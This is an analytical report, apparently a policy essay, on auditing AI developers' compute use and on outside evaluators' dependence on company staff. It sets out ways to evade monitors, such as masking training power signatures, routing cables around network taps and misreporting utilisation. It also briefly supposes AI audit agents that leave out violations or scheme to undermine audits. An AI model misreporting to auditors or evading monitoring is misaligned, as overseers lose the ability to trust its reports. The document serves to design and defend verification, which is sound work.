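Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more secrets. The three may be telling the truth as they understand it, since an employee can break a rule without realising it. But the company would say it acted on a policy breach whether or not it did, and employees who had broken the rules would have a reason to present themselves as whistleblowers.

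The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. OpenAI engineers who have to answer an assessor's questions now know that the company fired METR's main contact, who says it faulted how he talked to METR. Wang wrote that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be next. OpenAI disputes that, but engineers who are unsure will probably say less, so evaluators will get weaker testimony even if every interview is private.

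If OpenAI and METR agreed in advance, clearly and in writing, on what a contact could share, the contact could answer freely within those limits, and OpenAI could point to the exact rule if he broke one. An evaluator could also ask OpenAI to promise that, before punishing an employee for anything he said in an authorised interview, it will show the evidence to someone outside the company.

The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four assessors announced in November, but the agreements that followed limited conversations with employees more tightly than Altman's pledge had suggested. OpenAI may have added these limits because it believed employees had leaked secrets, or it may have planned them all along.

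### What the evaluators depend on

METR takes no payment for risk assessments and relies on donations. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It used roughly $400,000 in credits during the August review, less than 1% of that amount, so losing the credits would hardly threaten its finances.

Losing access would be much worse. METR's site lists 22 risk assessments and labels 19 of them as partnerships with a company. METR did the other three without a company's involvement, and all of them concerned publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. For the most advanced American models, METR needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public.

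So far, that permission rests largely on promises. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI says the accord includes an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an evaluator who thinks a company's terms are too narrow can only negotiate, publish a complaint or walk away.

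A court has more power than outside evaluators, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal messages and require its employees to testify under oath. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit may let the state read conversations at OpenAI that the company's invited assessors can't see.

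## What must an audit of compute use check, and which checks need the developer's staff?

An audit of compute use checks what a developer's chips have been doing, whereas the evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly study how models behave. An inspector can count chips and read meters, but some of the figures she needs usually come from the developer's engineers.

### The four checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, divides an audit of compute use into four checks. The paper is mainly about governments checking each other, but a regulator could apply the same checks to a company. They cover only large-scale use, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

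- **Accuracy:** Did the developer really run the jobs it declared? It might invent a harmless job to explain chip time it spent on something else.
- **Compliance:** Do the declared jobs have the properties the rules require? A developer might honestly declare a training run that used banned biological data.
- **Hidden workloads:** Did the declared clusters (groups of linked chips) also run something large that the developer left out?
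- **Hidden clusters:** Does the developer have other large clusters that it hasn't declared?

If a developer passes all four checks, its large-scale use of compute complies with the rules. A developer who wants to cheat will try to get past the check most likely to miss the violation, so the audit is only about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check.

| Check | Main evidence | Who normally holds it | Who normally interprets it |
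|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) | The developer | The developer's engineers |
| Compliance | The finished model, its data and its test results | The developer | The developer's researchers, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Hidden workloads | Scheduler logs, chip telemetry (readings that chips report about their own activity) and power readings | The developer or its cloud provider, with total electricity use at the utility | Engineers who run the cluster |
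| Hidden clusters | Chip sales, shipping records and satellite images | Chip makers, dealers and governments | Outside investigators |

The search for hidden clusters needs the developer's staff least. An auditor can start from the chip maker's sales records and check where a random sample of chips ended up. Satellite images can help find large data centres, though a developer could build one underground or disguise it as another kind of facility. The developer's staff are useful mainly as informants. A secret data centre also needs builders, guards, suppliers and accountants, and many of them will work for other companies.

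Accuracy is harder to check without the developer's help. An auditor can pick a random stretch of a declared training run, rerun it from the checkpoint before it, and see whether the result matches the checkpoint after it. She would rather do this on her own chips, because the developer may have tampered with its own. But the developer's engineers wrote the code for their machines, so Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer convert it to run on the auditor's.

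The engineer who converts the code is helping with the audit, but the auditor can test his work fairly well by checking whether the converted code reproduces the checkpoint. The match usually won't be exact, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. The auditor therefore has to allow for small differences, and a skilled forger may be able to exploit that allowance. Baker and colleagues warn that developers might fake results they never computed, and that catching them would take further tests.

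### Shavit's scheme, and what has been built since

Many of these ideas go back to a proposal by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how a government could detect a large training run that broke agreed rules. (Chinchilla was a language model made by DeepMind.) The scheme has three parts:

- **On the chip:** Built-in software, called firmware, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
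- **At the data centre:** The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints.
- **In the supply chain:** Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large run.

An inspector examines a random sample of the chips and asks the developer for the training transcript that explains each snapshot of model weights. The two sides then check whether training from the transcript would have produced those weights. They can compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data, so the inspector doesn't have to see the model. A snapshot that matches no transcript suggests an undeclared training run.

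Inspecting a sample of chips is enough because large runs use so many. If a hidden run used 2,000 of a cluster's 20,000 chips, an inspector who examined 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one that the run used. This assumes that she chooses the chips herself and that their firmware saved a snapshot during the run.

The scheme would make the audit much less dependent on what the staff say. Engineers can leave a job out of a spreadsheet, but they would have to defeat the firmware to leave it out of the chip's own log. They would still write the transcripts, but a false one should fail to reproduce the snapshot.

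Nobody has built the whole system. Shavit presented it as a design with open problems, and noted that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features on current chips are secure enough, because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware security.

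Some of the technology for such an audit already exists. Nvidia and other designers have added "confidential computing" to their chips, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that they don't show each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, to run confidential safety tests. Developers have also released a limited open-source tool for certifying how a model was trained. These steps are useful, but a pilot with a willing company gives little evidence of how well the technology would work with one that wanted to cheat.

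A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), does not rely on the AI chips. The auditor hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving the data centre, and the developer must later show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. This would help check accuracy and detect hidden workloads, but it does not test whether the declared jobs comply with the rules.

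### Compute accounting depends on utilisation

Compute accounting is a simpler way to look for hidden workloads. The data-centre inspection imagined earlier took for granted that each chip performed 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in ordinary use. That figure combines the chip's peak speed with its utilisation, the share of the peak that it achieves in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could use to calculate each customer's compute:

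compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a cluster has 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At full speed it would deliver 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation it would deliver about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer declares workloads that total 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 12% of the compute is unexplained.

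| Utilisation | Compute delivered (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 | None | 0% |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 0.7 × 10^25 | 12% |
| 45% | 7.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 21% |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 29% |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so might pose a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The unexplained compute is enough to train a model that crosses this threshold at 42% utilisation, but not at 40%.

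The inspector can count the chips, look up their peak speed and use electricity records to check when they were running. She will usually have to get the utilisation from the developer's engineers. They may read it from counters on the chips, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls the hardware these counters run on. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well the software is written. An engineer who wanted to hide a training run could report 35% instead of 40% without raising suspicion.

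An honest engineer can also mislead the inspector. A common way to calculate utilisation is to divide the useful work a job needed by the work the chips could have done at full speed. If the engineer counts only the declared jobs as the cluster's useful work, he will get 35%, and the accounts will balance however much work went undeclared. The inspector should therefore ask for the calculation as well as the figure.

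Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor assume high utilisation instead of accepting the developer's figure. She would calculate how many chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed for the declared jobs and treat the rest as unexplained. This stops a developer from hiding a training run by pretending to be inefficient. But an honest developer may really be inefficient. Utilisation of about 50% is already common in training. If the auditor assumed that figure but the cluster had really run at 35%, she would find 29% of the compute unexplained, even if the developer had declared everything.

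An auditor could avoid some false alarms by estimating what performance is achievable for each type of job. Otherwise, she will have to ask the engineers why their cluster is so slow, and she may not know enough to judge the answer. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the auditor help developers run their chips more efficiently, perhaps for a fee, since this would save them money.

A dishonest developer could also inflate its declared workloads by padding its code with unnecessary instructions, so that a declared job seems to explain more compute than it should. Software also often repeats some calculations during training because this can be faster than storing the results. These repeats add operations that the model doesn't strictly need, so the auditor has to count them on both sides of the account or on neither.

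### Reading the chips' activity from their power supply

Auditors can use sensors outside the chips to check the engineers' figures. Power readings don't convert exactly to FLOP, because the energy used per operation varies with the type of job and the chip's speed and temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, its cluster's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. But auditors can also use sensors to look for the pattern of a particular kind of work.

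*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current to graphics processors, the most common AI chips, while they were idle, training models or answering queries. A program learned the pattern of current during permitted work (idling and answering queries) and raised an alarm when the current differed from it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways.

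When Kimpson ran the program as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if 20,000 chips each had a monitor with this rate, inspectors would face about 2,300 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, since a large training run uses thousands.

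The weakness is in the recording of permitted work. If the operator leaves out idle time, the monitor raises an alarm during almost all idling, so everyone notices the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal, and may then miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. The auditor therefore needs to know what the chips are doing while the operator's staff make the recording, which is close to what she bought the monitor to find out.

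She could instead measure the whole building with a few standard electricity meters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how this might work. Training repeats the same step many times, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, unlike the power used to answer queries. But filtering out a band of frequencies near that rhythm would remove the signal and leave the rest of the reading looking normal. Baker and colleagues note that measuring each chip would be more precise but might require changes to the servers. The developer's technicians would probably have to make or supervise those changes.

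### Why labelling is harder than counting

An auditor can check compliance with some rules without knowing what each computing job was for. To enforce a cap on how many chips a company may own, she only has to look for hidden clusters. But if a developer had promised to use a fifth of its compute for safety research, she would need to know the purpose of every large job.

An auditor can't tell from the chips what a model was trained for. Shavit observed that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. Even with the code and data, the auditor may not be able to tell. Suppose an engineer trains a model to find security holes in software. The safety team might use it to learn how dangerous such models are, and the product team might sell it. The auditor could re-run the training, confirm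 that the developer had described every step accurately, and still not know which team the engineer had trained it for.

Automatic classifiers can help with broader categories. Baker and colleagues think that measurements such as power use may distinguish development from deployment, but are too coarse to distinguish kinds of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) adds that power readings alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations. When it appeared, nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Kimpson's experiment has begun that testing, but its monitor detects departures from permitted work and can't distinguish a safety experiment from a commercial one.

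Even the line between training a model and answering users can be unclear. Developers often have a model answer thousands of questions and then train on the best answers. Generating those answers uses the chips in much the same way as serving paying customers, but it counts as development because the developer uses the answers for training.

For many jobs, the label will be a project code or a short description that the job's author typed in. The auditor can compare it with other evidence, such as whose budget paid for the job, which team asked for it and where the results went, but she will often still need the author to explain it. His answer can be honest and still mislead her. If his experiment served both safety and product research, and his employer wants credit for safety work, he can truthfully call it safety research.

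Such choices can affect the result more than an error in utilisation. Suppose the developer reports that 20% of its compute went to safety research, but half of that compute could just as fairly be counted as product research. The true share could then be as low as 10%, even if the auditor has accounted for every chip-hour.

### What counts as training compute?

Purpose also affects which computation counts toward the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the Act includes computation used in "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment." An auditor who took this wording literally would have to find out what the developer intended.

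*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more mechanical rule. It would count any computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The paper is an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position.

The choice of rule can greatly change the total. AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting the games as well as the training makes the total more than 500 times larger. Erben and colleagues would count the games, because the moves depended on the program's skill at the time and would have been less useful to another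 program.

The proposed rule would leave out the compute used to generate a standard dataset that other models could reuse. A developer could therefore use a great deal of compute to have one model write training text for another, and argue that the text was reusable. The rule also seems to exclude experiments whose models the developer throws away, even though those experiments may have taught its researchers how to build the final model. It is a sensible way to compare finished models, but a poor measure of how much compute a company uses for development.

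To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. For a model that took 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, this could exempt up to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold. They argue that thresholds are set in factors of ten, so an error of this size rarely matters. That is reasonable when a regulator wants to know roughly how large a model is, but an inspector couldn't tell whether 12% of a cluster's compute was missing if the developer's records left out nearly 20%.

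### European methods for checking a declared figure

The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, which gives them a reason to report too little. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for two estimates of the training compute. The hardware-based estimate uses the formula given earlier, with the number of chips, the time and the utilisation. The parameter-based estimate uses the size of the model and its training data:

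training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer says it used 16,000 of the chips in the example for 80 days at 40% utilisation, the hardware-based estimate is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the first figure.

Agreement between the two estimates can catch a careless mistake, but the developer's staff supply the inputs to both. The documents at McKesson and Robbins agreed with one another because the company's own staff had supplied them. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing the estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting. The method is also imprecise. Among the 23 pairs of estimates they examined, the two figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they suggest treating a gap as implausible only if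 it exceeds a factor of ten. A developer that had used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could halve the tokens and chip-hours it reported, and both estimates would then agree perfectly and fall below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Cloud providers can supply better evidence, because they record which customers used which chips and for how long, and they have a reason to keep these records accurate because they bill from them. But a provider that doesn't look inside its customers' jobs may still have to assume a typical utilisation to estimate compute use. A developer could also split a run between several providers. The evidence is much less independent if the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as at Google. A further problem for European regulators is that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

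A regulator can also estimate a model's training compute from how well it performs on standard tests. Performance generally improves with compute, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute would deserve a closer look. Outsiders can run these tests with almost no help from the developer's staff. But a good score may only mean the developer found a more efficient way to train, and outsiders can't test a model the company keeps for its own use.

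## Which safeguards are proposed for auditing developers' compute use?

An inspector who audits a developer's compute use usually gets her most important facts, such as utilisation and the purpose of each job, from the developer's engineers. Researchers have proposed several ways to make her less dependent on them. Some proposals would place outsiders inside the company or give employees reasons to report violations. Others would collect evidence with devices that the staff can't alter undetected, or have AI systems read the records. Most of these ideas have not been put into practice. Many come from work on a possible treaty between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

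### Inspectors who work inside the company

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes whole-lab inspection, which needs no new devices. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside employees in the other country's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to everything, including internal messages, work logs, code and chip telemetry, but couldn't change files or start jobs. They would also question employees and examine the hardware.

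In the imaginary data-centre inspection, this would let the inspector search the logs herself instead of relying on an engineer to type her queries. If the log labels a large job as customer traffic, she could also check that label against the messages the team sent one another in the week the job ran. AI Frontiers suggests starting with the jobs that use the most compute and checking whether they are research into making models more capable. This order is sensible, although a developer could split a large run into smaller jobs to keep it off the top of the list.

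AI Frontiers expects access to be easy to arrange, because AI companies already log their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. But the company's technicians would have to connect these systems and grant the permissions. If they leave out a second scheduler, the inspector's searches will miss it, just as the engineer's did. The inspector can test for this by picking racks at random on the data-centre floor and checking that their jobs appear in her logs.

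Companies would object that inspectors could take their trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and publish research, and a rival government can bribe staff or break into the network. This is a fair point about governments, but a spy has to decide what to steal and may get caught, whereas an inspector would have permission to read nearly everything. If spies could already see as much as inspectors would, governments would have little need for inspectors. Inspections would add to the loss, though perhaps by less than companies fear.

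*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether organisations are obeying limits on AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. One of the 28 is to keep full-time auditors inside the organisations most likely to break the rules, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An international authority would employ these auditors, so the company couldn't choose them the way OpenAI and Anthropic chose their evaluators.

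A milder version has the company keep records of its meetings, code changes and compute jobs, and hand over the ones that inspectors request. Scher thinks companies would accept this more readily than having resident auditors, but considers it weaker evidence. Inspectors can only request a record if they have some idea that it exists, and the company's staff then fetch it. The company could enter its code in a cryptographically signed ledger as it goes along, which would stop staff from rewriting an old entry after a request arrives, but not from leaving something out.

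### Giving employees reasons to speak

Large training runs involve many people, any of whom might disclose what they know. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers had credited for three well-known models or model families: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. They use the term "personnel-based verification" for methods that draw on what such people know, including interviews, whistleblower programmes and the work of national intelligence agencies.

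One proposed version of a whistleblower programme would let employees confidentially read some of what their employer had told the auditors. An engineer who remembers a large training run might then notice that the company hadn't reported it. Employees would also meet the inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for the company to keep a potential informant away from them. If everyone attended these meetings, attendance wouldn't identify anyone as a possible informant.

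Paying whistleblowers could also help. Scher points to the SEC's programme, which offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In the earlier example of a developer facing a $10 million fine for a hidden run, the technician who could conceal it valued her job at only $200,000, so the company could easily buy her silence. A 10% reward would pay her $1 million. The company could still offer one technician more than that, but if ten people knew about the run, matching the reward for all of them would cost as much as the fine.

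A careful violator would respond by telling fewer people. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden run has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. If only five know, it is about 10%. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might use a small, well-vetted group and keep it under surveillance. They also warn that AI systems may soon do much of the work that now requires hundreds of people, and suggest training those systems to report violations. The developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it could also report the violation.

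The proposals for interviews are less convincing. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to agreed topics to protect secrets, and suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers. Such interviewers might reassure a host government that a rival isn't using the interviews to spy, but they do little for an engineer who fears his own employer. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to guard against interviewer misconduct. If that country is suspected of cheating, its official would inhibit the researcher much as Iraqi minders inhibited scientists in 2002.

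Baker and colleagues also mention a more drastic way to protect secrets: physically isolating the auditors. Volunteers would examine the developer's models and code on site and send out very little, perhaps only a yes or no on whether the developer had complied. The developer would then have less reason to censor what the auditors see. But an isolated auditor still needs someone to explain unfamiliar systems, and the only people she can easily ask work for the developer. She can't check their answers with a colleague outside. It would help to isolate several auditors together, including one who knows that kind of system well.

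### Records and devices outside the engineers' control

The easiest safeguard is for the auditor to choose her own sample of records, which stops the developer's staff from replacing bad ones. This works only if she has a complete list of the records, and the developer usually keeps that list.

A cloud provider's billing records offer a partial check on that list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as usable now, but notes that each provider sees only its own customers and that the records don't cover data centres the developer owns. It also cites classifiers that used measurements such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in tests where nobody was disguising the work.

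A counter built into each chip could record the operations it performs, so the auditor wouldn't have to ask an engineer for the chip's utilisation. Current chips have counters for finding faults, but a tamper-resistant version still has to be developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have it.

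Separate monitoring devices avoid the wait for new chips. A network tap, for example, copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the design of each device and take a random sample apart, to assure the auditor that the devices aren't rigged and the developer that they aren't being used to spy. Precise monitoring might take one device per chip, or millions in all. Taps that captured everything the chips send one another would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the networking hardware. Using fewer devices, perhaps one for each rack of servers, would be cheaper but would leave more room for undeclared work.

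### One re-run check, from recording to comparison

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how taps and re-runs could work together. The paper is a working draft from MIRI that invites experts to find its mistakes. It would put taps on the cables that connect a group of AI chips to the outside world, and would allow the group no other connection. Suppose that a customer sends a question to a model running on those chips:

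1. **Recording:** The question and the model's answer pass through the tap, which converts the traffic into hashes without interpreting it.
2. **Commitment:** The tap sends the hashes to the auditor and the developer. The developer calculates them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. **Storage:** The developer keeps the original traffic and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
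4. **Challenge:** Days or months later, the auditor picks some hashes at random and sends her choice to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
5. **Supply:** The developer gives those computers the matching traffic, together with the details they need to repeat the job, such as which model it used. The computers check that the traffic produces the same hashes.
6. **Re-run:** Fast chips put the question to the model again. They don't receive the recorded answer, so they can't pass the test by copying it.
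7. **Comparison:** A simpler, more secure computer compares the new answer with the recorded one. The developer, the auditor and a third party each trust a different set of machines, and no verdict leaves the site unless all the sets agree.

The auditor has the hashes before anyone knows which ones she will pick, so the developer can't alter a record after hearing her choice. If the developer loses the traffic, or supplies traffic that doesn't match the hashes, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, either the developer described the job wrongly or something malfunctioned. The developer's secrets stay inside the building, because the auditor normally sees only hashes and a verdict.

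The auditor also needs to check only a small sample. Suppose the taps record a million items a day, 1,000 of them belong to a disguised job, and a re-run would expose any of the 1,000. If she picks 3,000 items at random, she has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000.

A job that sends nothing through the cables is harder to detect, and chips can train a model for weeks while communicating mainly with one another. Cankaya writes that monitoring training would require enclosing a much larger group of chips, possibly the whole cluster, or tapping the far busier links between them. Another suggestion is to fill the machines' memory with random data and check that all of it is there, which would erase any undeclared, partly trained model. Wiping the working memory of a group of chips might take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks could take hours.

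### What technicians could still do

The re-run check makes the auditor less dependent on what engineers tell her, but she still relies on technicians to fit the taps to the developer's cables, power them and replace failed parts. A technician could defeat the check by running an extra cable around a tap, and every recorded hash would still look correct. Cankaya does not cover secure installation in the draft and lists how to fit and power the taps as an open question.

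The draft assumes strict physical security once the system is running. Cameras, sensors or guards would monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and inspectors would check the equipment at random. Baker and colleagues expect that the host's representatives might accompany the inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control. An escort does less harm here than in an interview, where his presence can make the interviewee nervous, but he can still learn which devices interest the inspector.

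Whistleblowers would also make the devices harder to defeat, because the technician who lays a secret cable and whoever ordered it both know about it and could report it. Baker and colleagues value personnel-based methods partly for this reason.

Malfunctions could bring the engineers back into the audit. If one honest re-run in 100,000 fails because of a fault, an auditor who makes 3,000 checks a day will see a false alarm about once a month. To find the cause, she would probably have to ask the people who run the machines. Cankaya worries that a cheater could blame a real mismatch on a malfunction, and that an auditor who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate, but the draft doesn't include a procedure for this.

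Nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a determined government. Cankaya wants a system that can be installed within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. But some parts do not yet exist in the form the draft calls for, including a device that strips hidden messages out of network traffic and is simple enough to trust. Baker and colleagues similarly expected in 2025 that a violator could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

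AI Frontiers concludes that governments should send inspectors instead of waiting for better devices. That seems right if they need an agreement soon. Meanwhile, a willing company could host the devices and let outside experts try to defeat them. This would cost little and wouldn't require a treaty.

### AI systems as auditors

Inspectors with full access would have far too much to read. Baker and colleagues consider using AI auditors that would run a test and use the result to design the next one, as human auditors do. Someone could then erase the AI's memory so that it retained no secret designs, which is impossible with a human auditor. Scher considers automated methods the best way to monitor declared organisations, with humans looking only at suspicious cases.

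How much independence this adds depends on who supplies the AI and who gives it instructions. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could direct either the company's own AI agents or outside systems that they trust. The company's agent is the worse choice because the company trained it, runs it on its own machines and can add instructions that the inspector never sees. In an audit, such an agent is effectively a member of the company's staff. If an inspector asks it to find undeclared training runs, it might report several harmless irregularities, which she can check, but leave out an important one that she won't know about. The researchers who used AI agents to read transcripts at OpenAI faced a version of this problem.

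An auditor could test the AI agent supplied by the audited company by hiding invented violations among the records. If the agent finds 18 out of 20, it probably notices most violations of that kind. But an auditor with read-only access couldn't add anything to the live logs and would have to plant the violations in a copy, and a company that wanted to cheat could train its agent to behave well on copies. A better check is to have an AI from another supplier read a random sample of the same records.

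If an outside AI runs on the company's machines, the company may be able to read or change its instructions. If it runs elsewhere, the company has to send its secrets off-site. If they work, sealed computers like those in Cankaya's draft could solve both problems.

Scher adds that inspectors would have to confirm that the AI reviewed the code every time it was supposed to, that it was competent, that nobody could trick it and that it wasn't trying to sabotage the audit. An engineer might try to trick it with a code comment saying that an earlier review had approved that section. Brundage and colleagues also think auditors will eventually have to plan for AI systems that scheme to undermine audit results.

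Erasing the AI's memory could make its work harder to check. If its reasoning is erased too, nobody can find out why it approved a particular job. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough for another auditor to repeat the work. The two sides could keep a sealed record at the site that neither could open alone, in case a second auditor needed it.

### Rules about who audits and how thoroughly

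The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose show how much an auditor has relied on the company's word. They matter a great deal for compute because the evidence differs at each level. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates, and the readiness dates are its forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Evidence about compute | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
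| 2 | Records of how the company allocated its compute | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Detailed logs, continuous monitoring and cryptographic evidence of how the company trained its models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and laboratory tests on sample hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

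An auditor at the second level can catch carelessness and gaps between a company's policies and its practice, but she assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her, so she can't detect an undisclosed training run. The inspector in the imaginary data centre is looking for such a run, so she would need the third level. A company could pass a second-level audit and truthfully advertise the result while hiding a million chip-hours.

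Brundage and colleagues also propose rules to keep auditors independent. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. A lead auditor couldn't directly own shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose theirs. These rules, which are familiar from finance, limit the auditor's ties to the company, but an auditor who obeyed them all could still depend on the company's engineer for every figure.

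Brundage and colleagues propose an exception to the waiting period that could reduce that dependence. Because few people have the necessary skills, recent employees of AI companies could join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical job. A former engineer may be able to tell whether his old colleagues' explanation of a slow cluster is plausible, and he no longer depends on the company for his salary. But he may still own shares in it, which Brundage and colleagues note are often hard to sell quickly if the company is private. He could explain the systems while somebody else judged the results.

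Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, so that the company doesn't benefit from withholding a record. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, and suggest that a second auditor with the same access could repeat some audits, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat.

### Too few auditors, and sites they can't enter

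There may not be enough people to carry out these safeguards. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to advanced AI. If 10,000 of them worked at monitored organisations, one resident auditor for every 50 researchers would mean 200 auditors. By comparison, METR has placed six people in Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics, including graduate students, and giving them extra training. Automated searches would also help. But an auditor who doesn't understand the company's systems will rely on its staff, so quickly hiring many inexperienced auditors could increase the dependence they were supposed to reduce.

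Classified data centres are harder to audit. Brundage and colleagues expect that fourth-level audits will probably need government involvement and may require auditors with security clearances. That could work for a country inspecting its own companies. In an international audit, however, the government under inspection would grant the clearances, and it could reject the most capable inspectors without revealing why.

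Re-run checks might suit classified military sites better than whole-lab inspection, since only hashes and verdicts would leave the site. Someone would still have to inspect the wiring, and a military that won't let foreigners read its files may also object to that. The two governments could instead agree to exempt classified sites, but they would then need to limit how many chips those sites could hold and find a way to verify the limit.

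None of these safeguards covers a site that the inspectors don't know about. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Large ones require thousands of chips, which governments can try to trace, but research can require far fewer. Scher cites a finding that around half of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide.

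### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Dependence removed | Dependence left | Readiness | Cost to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection and resident auditors | Staff no longer choose or fetch the records | Staff connect the logs and explain them | Needs no new technology, according to AI Frontiers in August 2026 | High, because inspectors can read nearly everything |
| Records on request | With a signed ledger, staff can't rewrite old entries | Staff decide what to record and retrieve it | Easier than resident auditors, according to Scher in June 2026 | Moderate |
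| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Managers no longer control all the testimony | Someone who knows has to be willing to talk | Simple to set up, according to Scher | Low if the topics are narrow |
| Isolated auditors | Staff have less reason to censor the evidence | Staff supply the evidence and explain it | A proposal only | Low while the isolation holds |
| Samples the auditor chooses | Staff can't swap out bad records | Staff may control the list she chooses from | Usable now | Low |
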